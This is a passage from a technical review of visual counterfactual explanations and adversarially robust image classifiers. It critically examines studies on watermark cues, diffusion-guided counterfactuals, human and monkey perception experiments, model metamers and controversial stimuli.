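A tidier image can hide a classifier's reliance on the background. Suppose a linear model's weights have size 3 on the 1,000 values that make up the object and size 1 on the 9,000 values of the background. For this same model, the background supplies 75% of the rise in the score under an ℓ∞ attack, 50% under ℓ2, 25% under ℓ1.5 and none under ℓ1. A change confined to the object therefore does not show that the classifier ignores the background, and robust ResNets often depended heavily on the background in the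 noise and background-swap tests. Someone looking for background cues should also run the attack with ℓ2 or ℓ∞, even if people like the resulting images less.

### A watermark on the apples

When Boreiko and colleagues made counterfactuals for "granny smith", an apple variety, text-like marks kept appearing in the pictures. Almost none of the training photographs for this class contained ordinary text, but 90 of the 1,300 had a watermark, 53 of them from the photo agency iStockphoto. No other class seemed to have so many copies of a single watermark.

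They then tested the association directly by adding an imitation of the watermark to the test photographs. With the watermark added, one photograph of a bell pepper was classified as "granny smith" with 65% confidence. The table gives the results for the robust model and two standard ones. Precision is the share of photographs classified as "granny smith" that show one. The last column is not in the paper. It follows from the published precision and recall, which imply 30 test photographs of the apple.

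| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Precision for "granny smith" | Photographs wrongly given that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5%, 50.4% | 61.1%, 43.8% | 14, 27 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0%, 62.3% | 90.3%, 53.2% | 3, 22 |
| Standard EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6%, 84.1% | 90.3%, 68.3% | 3, 13 |

The search used only the robust model, yet the cue it suggested also affected both standard models, but the effect is small. If the other classes also had 30 test photographs each, the watermark reduced the standard ResNet-50's correct answers by about 4,000, while only 19 more photographs were classified as "granny smith". Boreiko and colleagues attribute the general loss to lines in the watermark that resemble bows, safety pins and reels. A different watermark of the same size would have been a good control, because any large mark might push a few photographs into this class.

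There is less evidence for their second case. Turning a coral reef into a "tiger shark" produced a shark, but turning it into a "white shark" produced a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the diver, so the classifier plausibly learned to associate cages with white sharks. Adding cages to other underwater photographs would be a stronger test.

### Copy-and-paste tests

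Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, made this kind of check part of the method. They used an image generator to design patches that make a classifier mistake one class for another. A patch that contains a recognisable object might still work through a hidden pattern, so they tested the object separately:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, and design several patches that work on many photographs of the source class.
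2. Have a person look for a motif in the patches that resembles a natural object.
3. Paste an ordinary photograph of that object into photographs of the source class.
4. Compare the classifier's confidence in the target class before and after.

The pasted photograph contains none of the optimised pattern, so any effect must come from the photograph itself. For example, patches that made the classifier label bees as flies contained colourful balls. The balls suggested traffic lights, and pasting a traffic light into photographs of bees raised the classifier's confidence in "fly". The patches looked different when the source photographs showed traffic lights instead of bees. A patch therefore suggests what the classifier associates with the target class given what is already in the picture, and the association may not hold in other pictures.

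Casper and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proof of concept. For most attacks they allowed up to ten natural patches, and they displayed the six photographs out of 50 in which the classifier's confidence in the target class rose most. An auditor should choose the object in advance and report all 50 results. The auditor should also paste in unrelated objects of the same size, since covering part of a bee could change the classifier's answer regardless of what covers it.

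### The accuracy cost of a robust classifier

A counterfactual made with a robust model explains that robust model, but most classifiers in use are standard. The watermark study therefore tested each standard model separately. An organisation could instead replace its standard classifier with a robust one, so the counterfactuals explain the model it uses.

On ImageNet in 2022, the robust ResNet-50 in the table was 18.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard one and 29.1 points less accurate than the EfficientNet. So on at least 29.1% of the test photographs, the EfficientNet was right and the robust model was wrong. For those photographs, the robust model's pictures explain a different answer from the EfficientNet's.

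Robust training reduced accuracy less on easier tasks and with smaller training radii. In 2020, Augustin, Meinke and Hein reported CIFAR-10 accuracies of 96.2% for a standard model, 94.0% for adversarial training at a radius of 0.25 and 90.8% at 0.5. Their method, RATIO, reached 93.5% with the smaller radius and was about as robust as ordinary adversarial training with the larger one. On Restricted ImageNet, the standard model scored 96.6% and RATIO 95.5%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where the standard model scored 81.5% and RATIO 74.4%. Newer robust networks may have reduced these gaps.

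### Borrowing a robust model

Other researchers keep the standard classifier and borrow a robust model to make its counterfactuals visible. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, combined the two with a diffusion model:

1. Add noise to the photograph, about halfway along the diffusion model's schedule, so that its rough layout survives.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean picture, and compute two gradients for the target class: v from the standard classifier and w from the robust one.
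3. If w is more than 30° away from v, turn it towards v until the angle is exactly 30°.
4. Remove a little noise while moving the picture in this direction and back towards the original photograph.
5. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.

Guiding the search with a standard transformer's gradient alone hardly changed the images. When the robust model also guided the search, the same transformer's counterfactuals showed clear features of the target class.

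The geometry of step 3 gives a reason for caution. Let v̂ be v scaled to length 1, and let r̂ be the part of w at right angles to v, also scaled to length 1. The adjusted direction is then

u = cos 30° · v̂ + sin 30° · r̂ ≈ 0.87v̂ + 0.5r̂

Moving along u raises the standard classifier's score at 87% of the fastest possible rate, but to first order the whole rise comes from v̂, because the borrowed part, r̂, is at right angles to the classifier's gradient. If v̂ looks like static and r̂ looks like lava, a viewer will see lava appear on a mountain as the confidence in "volcano" rises, even though the static is causing the rise. The gradient changes as the picture changes, so the lava may start to affect the score over many steps, but a high final confidence doesn't show that it did.

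Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how much the borrowed robust model contributes. They made counterfactuals from 300 ImageNet photographs for several classifiers, including an AlexNet with random weights, which has learned nothing about the classes. They then used other classifiers to classify the results. The table compares the full method with a version without the robust model's gradient, and the ranges cover the results from these other classifiers.

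| Classifier to be explained | It gives the target class: full method, without robust gradient | Other classifiers give the target class: full method, without robust gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained AlexNet | 0%, 0% | 14–23%, 0–4% |
| AlexNet | 99%, 98% | 32–43%, 3–10% |
| ConvNeXt | 95%, 83% | 28–54%, 1–20% |
| Swin transformer | 90%, 71% | 30–64%, 1–28% |

Pictures made to explain an untrained network still showed features of the target class, and these features almost vanished without the robust model. The trained classifiers did contribute something, since other classifiers recognised the target class more often in their pictures. But without the robust model's gradient, most of the pictures still changed the explained classifier's prediction, while few led other classifiers to predict the target class. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any picture that the explained classifier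 doesn't assign to the target class. That would remove every picture for the untrained network, but it wouldn't help with a standard classifier that static alone can cause to predict the target class.

Borrowing guidance from a robust model also makes it harder to compare classifiers. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues made counterfactuals for three standard networks and found that, for all three, the images changed mainly in the roofs and towers when the target was a stupa or a church. They inferred that the networks use these features. But the same robust model guided all three searches, so that model could have produced the agreement. Repeating the search with an untrained network in place of the standard one, still guided by the robust model, would show how often these changes appear anyway.

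### Borrowing a geometry or a generator

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, from January 2026, describes a method that borrows even more. It uses a generator, g, which turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and searches for a path of such lists from the original photograph to a real picture of the target class. The path should be short as measured by the layers hₖ of a robust ResNet-50, so the search minimises a weighted sum of

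‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²

over the steps and layers. The standard classifier enters only in the second stage, when the end of the path can move. The search then pulls the end back towards the original photograph while a growing penalty keeps the classifier's answer at the target class.

The end of the path therefore looks like a dog before the classifier has any influence. The classifier mainly affects how far back the picture can move before it is no longer classified as a dog. The paper's own comparison supports this reading. A simpler search through a generator, guided by a robust classifier, produced pictures with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 13.2 (lower is better), while the new method reached 8.5 when explaining a standard classifier. According to the paper, the method's behaviour comes mainly from the robust geometry, whether or not the explained classifier is robust. This helps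 realism, but it makes a natural-looking result weak evidence about the classifier.

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes a method that needs no robust model, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. The method uses a heat map to select the region to change, prunes the standard classifier's adversarial gradient and passes the result to a diffusion model. The diffusion model can still add details that are typical of the target class in photographs but don't affect the classifier's answer.

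*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to turn images of one class directly into images of another. It pairs each photograph with a similar one that the classifier assigns to the target class, and the generator learns to turn the first into the second. An extra loss favors outputs that change the classifier's prediction. Two accurate classifiers would assign nearly all photographs to the same classes, and so give nearly the same pairs, even if one relied on the animal and the other on the background. Only the extra loss could then make their counterfactuals differ.

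In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that generator-based methods neglect the features and decision boundaries of the classifier being explained. They instead work in the classifier's second-to-last layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. They move a photograph's features straight across this boundary to the mirror image of their starting point, so the direction of the change comes entirely from the classifier. The two classes tie at the boundary, and their probabilities are swapped at the mirror image.

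They still need a second network to turn the altered features into a picture, and they train it partly to make its pictures look real. When they also trained it to keep its pictures close to the original photograph, it encoded the change in noise too faint to see. They replaced that requirement with one that keeps the distances between pictures proportional to the distances between their features. This discourages hidden noise, but the second network still fills in any visual detail that the classifier's features don't specify.

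## Experiments with human observers

People who don't know which model made an image or which class to look for can judge it more fairly than the researchers who made it. Researchers can also use their answers to compare a model with human vision on images that have no agreed label.

### Naming an animal after 200 milliseconds

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online and asked them to name the animal in each image. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and then nine buttons in random positions: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Some trials showed a plain circle or triangle instead. The researchers used these trials to measure how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for it.

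The images came from attacks on four ResNet-50s, one of them standard and the other three trained to be robust at ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. Untargeted attacks moved each photograph away from its own class, and targeted attacks moved it towards each of the other eight classes.

At a probe radius of 30, untargeted attacks on the network with a training radius of 3 kept people from naming the original class in about 90% of their answers. Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect. In targeted attacks on the networks with training radii of 3 and 10, people named the target class about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending the photograph with a real photograph of the target class, within the same radius, had no effect.

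The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who recognised nothing in the photograph and pressed one of nine buttons at random would avoid the original class 8 times in 9, or 89% of the time. An attack that only made the photograph unrecognisable would therefore give almost the same result. The targeted result is much stronger evidence, because an unrecognisable photograph would not lead people to choose one particular animal.

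The list of buttons may still have raised the 60% figure, since people could choose a class the picture only faintly resembled. The researchers repeated the targeted attack from other starting images, again at a radius of 30.

| Starting image | Answers naming the target class |
|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet photograph | 60% |
| Photograph of the same classes from another source | 51% |
| Arbitrary photograph from the internet or social media | 55% |
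| Random noise | 70% |

Random noise gave the highest rate, although the researchers noted that the pictures made from it were often unconvincing for some classes. Noise contains no original animal to compete with the target, so a vague resemblance may be enough for a person to choose the target from nine buttons. Someone who chose "frog" from the list might not have said "frog" without it.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people can reliably anticipate the labels that machines give to adversarial images, including images that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. In the study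 by Gaziv and colleagues, however, the standard network's images had no targeted effect, even though they came with the same nine answer buttons as the robust networks' images. The buttons may have enlarged the effect of the robust networks' images, but they can't have created it.

People also needed about twice as large a perturbation as a robust network before their answers changed equally often. This comparison uses a second network of the same kind, trained from a different random start, and is the fairest one because the attack had no access to that network or to the people. More robust training did not close the gap. Images from the network with a training radius of 10 disrupted people's answers less than those from the network with a radius of 3, and images from the network with a radius of 1 matched human responses less well. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds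 made little difference, so the effect does not depend on a very brief glimpse.

Gaziv and colleagues call a radius of 30 small compared with the random noise that people tolerate and the typical distance between photographs, but a change of that size can be easy to see. People's tolerance of random noise is also a poor guide to their tolerance of a chosen change. In a space of 150,528 values, random noise of length 30 typically moves the image by only about 0.08 (30/√150,528) along any one direction, while an attack can move it the full 30 along a single direction. Repainting a patch of 40 by 40 pixels with an average change of 0.4 per value is a change of length about 28, and a patch of that size can hold an animal's face. It is therefore less surprising than it sounds that a change of 30 can turn one animal into another. The new finding is that following a robust network's gradient reliably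 leads to such a change.

The finding of "almost no effect" also applies only to the choice between nine names. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that subtle adversarial changes influence human judgements. A perturbation can slightly shift someone's impression of an image without changing which name they choose.

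### When the original label stops fitting

Attacks can change what people see even at the radius used to train and test robust models. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a record at the time. On CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation within that radius has an ℓ2 norm of at most about 1.7, well below the probe radius of 4.7 in the 2018 comparison.

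The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after the attack. Three members of the research team labelled these attacked images and then the originals. GPT-4, which can process images, also labelled the attacked versions. The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their label. Their projections of how robustness grows with model size and training data also level off near 90%.

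Judging by their accuracy on the originals, the three people would have made some of these errors without the attack, mislabelling 3% or 4% of the test set. The researchers' stricter count better reflects the attack's own effect. They called an attacked image invalid unless at least two of the four raters, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of them, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack seems to have made the image look like another class. The rest were ambiguous.

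Three raters from the team that made the images are too few for a precise estimate, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The figure also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network. An attack aimed at human vision would presumably cause people to make more mistakes.

The result undermines the convention in adversarial training of keeping the original label for every allowed change. If a change turns a horse into something most people call a dog, the label is still "horse", so training penalises the network for agreeing with people. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid images. When they removed the invalid images from the test set, the same network's accuracy under attack rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

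The original label is an even worse standard for a large-epsilon example, because the attack can change what the picture shows much more. The natural replacement is the answers people give. If seven people in ten call the altered picture a dog and three call it a horse, a model that gives either answer is not simply wrong. Besides models that are too sensitive and change their answer when people do not, this standard reveals models that are too insensitive and keep their answer when people no longer see the object, a failure that robustness tests ignore.

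### Images that a model treats as equivalent

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested networks for excessive insensitivity in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to a person. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a given photograph at some stage of a network. Every later stage then responds almost identically too, and the network gives both images the same label.

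Feather and colleagues made metamers by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's activity matched its activity for a photograph. They kept a metamer only if this match was far closer than the match between two random photographs, and if the network put the metamer and the photograph in the same class. They then showed the metamers to groups of about 20 people, who chose among 16 categories. Engstrom and colleagues had earlier run almost the same search on robust networks, but judged the results by eye.

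People recognised metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks but were close to chance on those from the last stages. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were significantly more recognisable, but those from the late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. A search that favoured smooth images also made metamers from a standard network more recognisable, though less so than adversarial training did.

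As a control, Feather and colleagues trained networks on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones. This did not produce the same benefit. The result seems to conflict with the recognisable images that Kaur and colleagues obtained after training on random noise, but the amount of noise probably explains the difference. At Kaur and colleagues' lowest noise level, σ = 0.25, the noise on an ImageNet picture has a length of about 97, compared with a typical adversarial training radius of 3.

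A network's degree of robustness was a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers were. The two were correlated across 26 visual networks (ρ = 0.73), but mainly because adversarially trained networks as a group differed from the others. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but metamers were much more recognisable for the one with filters that prevent fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones when the network shrinks the image. Something that accompanies adversarial training may matter more than robustness itself.

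Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise. So a standard network ignores many differences that matter both to people and to other networks, and adversarial training makes it ignore fewer of them.

A network fails the test if its metamers are unrecognisable, but passing means little, since a network that copied its input would also pass. The search starts from noise, so the test is most informative about images far from photographs. The search may also sample a network's metamers unevenly, which could exaggerate or hide differences between networks.

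### Images on which robust models disagree

Another way to test models is to find images on which two of them disagree and ask people which is right. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) introduced this method for comparing networks as models of human vision. If one network classifies an image as a lion and the other as a race car, any human answer counts against at least one of them, and researchers don't have to decide on a correct label beforehand. In early tests on digits and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with robust networks over standard ones. Images on which two robust networks disagreed were often unrecognisable.

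Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this problem by searching through the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator. They used four ImageNet classifiers trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). For a pair of classifiers f₁ and f₂ and two different classes A and B, the search minimised

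−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where x is the generated image. The total is small only when the first classifier is confident of A and the second is confident of B. The search needed no gradients. It repeatedly generated a batch of images and moved towards those that scored best.

Reznik and colleagues used eight classes, including golden retrievers and garbage trucks, which gave 56 ordered pairs of classes. They kept three images for each combination of these pairs with the six pairs of classifiers, making 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images without a time limit, so every image received ten judgements. For each image, participants chose between the two labels on which the classifiers disagreed and rated their confidence.

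| Prediction of one person's choice by | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people | The same | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to divide two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers | All | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | All | 81.3% on average |

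The average over the four classifiers in the first row must be 50%, however good or bad they are, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. A single classifier could still have stood out. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%, so the others would have had to average below 50%. No classifier stood out in the real data, and the four scored between 45.3% and 54.5% even on images that all ten people classified the same way. On a measure that takes confidence into account, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly and the transformers showed no clear match.

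The 17 further classifiers provide better evidence of a general mismatch, because the search never used them and nothing forced their average to be 50%. They matched people 14 percentage points less often than people matched one another, and the best of them matched people only 73.2% of the time. How well they matched people was not significantly related to their size, accuracy on unaltered images or accuracy under attack.

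The images were still a hard test for these 17 classifiers, since they came from a search for weaknesses in similar ones. Nobody can search in the same way for images that two particular people would label differently, so the comparison probably favours the humans. The 14-point gap doesn't apply to ordinary photographs. The study also covered only ℓ∞ training at one radius and eight classes, and it offered a choice of only two labels, neither of which had to fit well.

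### Shared directions and different boundaries

These results are compatible if people and robust models respond to many of the same changes but place the boundaries between classes differently. Suppose that, in some direction from a dog to a cat, one robust model switches its answer after a change of length 10, people after 15 and a second robust model after 20. An attack of length 30 in this direction changes all three answers, so perturbations made with either model also change people's answers. But a search for images on which the two models disagree finds only images changed by between 10 and 20. If the images are spread evenly over that range, people agree with each model half the time. A third model that switches at 12 would agree with people on 70% of the images. People and all three models could still agree on every real photograph of a dog or a cat.

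Such differences can arise because, as Reznik and colleagues point out, adversarial training does not directly constrain where the boundaries lie beyond the training radius. That radius is small for their models, since an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most about 6 in a 224×224-pixel image. They suggest that classifiers trained to model what images of each class look like might match people better beyond the radius, but nobody has tested this with controversial images at ImageNet scale.

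A perturbation that follows a robust model's gradient can affect people even if the gradient doesn't closely match human vision. Suppose only 9% of the gradient's squared length lies along a direction that people respond to. A perturbation of length 30 along the gradient then moves the picture 0.3 × 30 = 9 units in that direction, over a hundred times as far as random noise of the same length typically would. People may see a new animal even though most of the perturbation means nothing to them. If such perturbations change people's answers, that is evidence that the model and people share some sensitivity, but it does not show that they use the same set of features.

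Differences in where the boundaries lie cannot explain unrecognisable metamers, which are not borderline cases between, say, a dog and a cat. Such a metamer keeps what the model needs to classify it as a dog but lacks what people need to recognise one, so the model must combine or ignore visual information in a way that people do not.

Part of the contrast may also come from the choice of models. Gaziv and colleagues used mainly ℓ2-robust ResNet-50s and found that ℓ∞-robust models were much less effective at steering images towards a chosen class. Reznik and colleagues tested only ℓ∞-robust models. Running the controversial-image test on the networks that Gaziv and colleagues used would show how much of the mismatch depends on the norm. Until then, a single ranking of models by how human-like they are would be misleading. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate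 Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, make the same point about deep networks in general, which they judge promising but not yet adequate as models of human object recognition.

### Recordings from neurons

Experiments on monkeys test shared sensitivity before anyone reports what an image shows, by recording from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain's object recognition pathway. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses of 21 IT recording sites, attacked the fitted model and showed the altered images to the monkey. They repeated the procedure over six days, refitting the model after each session.

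Relative to their normal range of responses, the sites were about ten times less sensitive to small perturbations than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in networks with a training radius of 3. The sites may be more sensitive than these results suggest, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of them. A perturbation of length 4 was typically enough to make a site respond as strongly to an image from its least preferred class as to one from its most preferred class.

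At a length of 10, the sites responded to the altered images with an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for images from their favourite classes. Yet the altered images usually did not look like the favourite class. A strong response at one site is therefore not the same as seeing a particular object, which presumably depends on many sites together.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* found a similar separation in three monkeys. Perturbations generated with a robust network raised the activity of chosen neural sites by an average of 2.7 standard deviations of their normal range, with much smaller effects on the other recorded sites. The changes to the images were nearly invisible to the researchers. The measured effects were smaller and less precise than the network predicted. The experiment did not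 measure what the monkeys perceived, so it is evidence that the network and the monkeys' neurons are sensitive to the same perturbations, but not that the network and the monkeys share categories.

Unlike those two studies, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) also steered neurons with a standard network for comparison, in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to sites in face-selective areas, and both predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. They then made a series of 11 images from each of ten photographs, intended to raise or lower a site's activity in even steps. The average correlation between intended and measured activity was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.711 and 0.308 in the second. By eye, the robust network's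 images emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. The averages come from only five sites in each monkey, but the difference was large in both.

The evidence for human brains is so far indirect. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to predict the brain scans of people looking at photographs. Perturbations made with robust networks looked meaningful and also changed the predictions of other fitted networks, whereas those made with standard networks mostly did not transfer. The brain responses to the altered images are only predicted, because the researchers did not show those images to people in a scanner.

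*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (2026) bears on whether a standard network lacks the relevant features or has them but its gradient doesn't reveal them. It describes recordings in which the networks that failed to steer neurons tended to add fine patterns that had little effect. Some of these networks could still predict which images made with other networks would work. A standard network can therefore respond to changes that drive real neurons, even though following its own gradient produces different changes.
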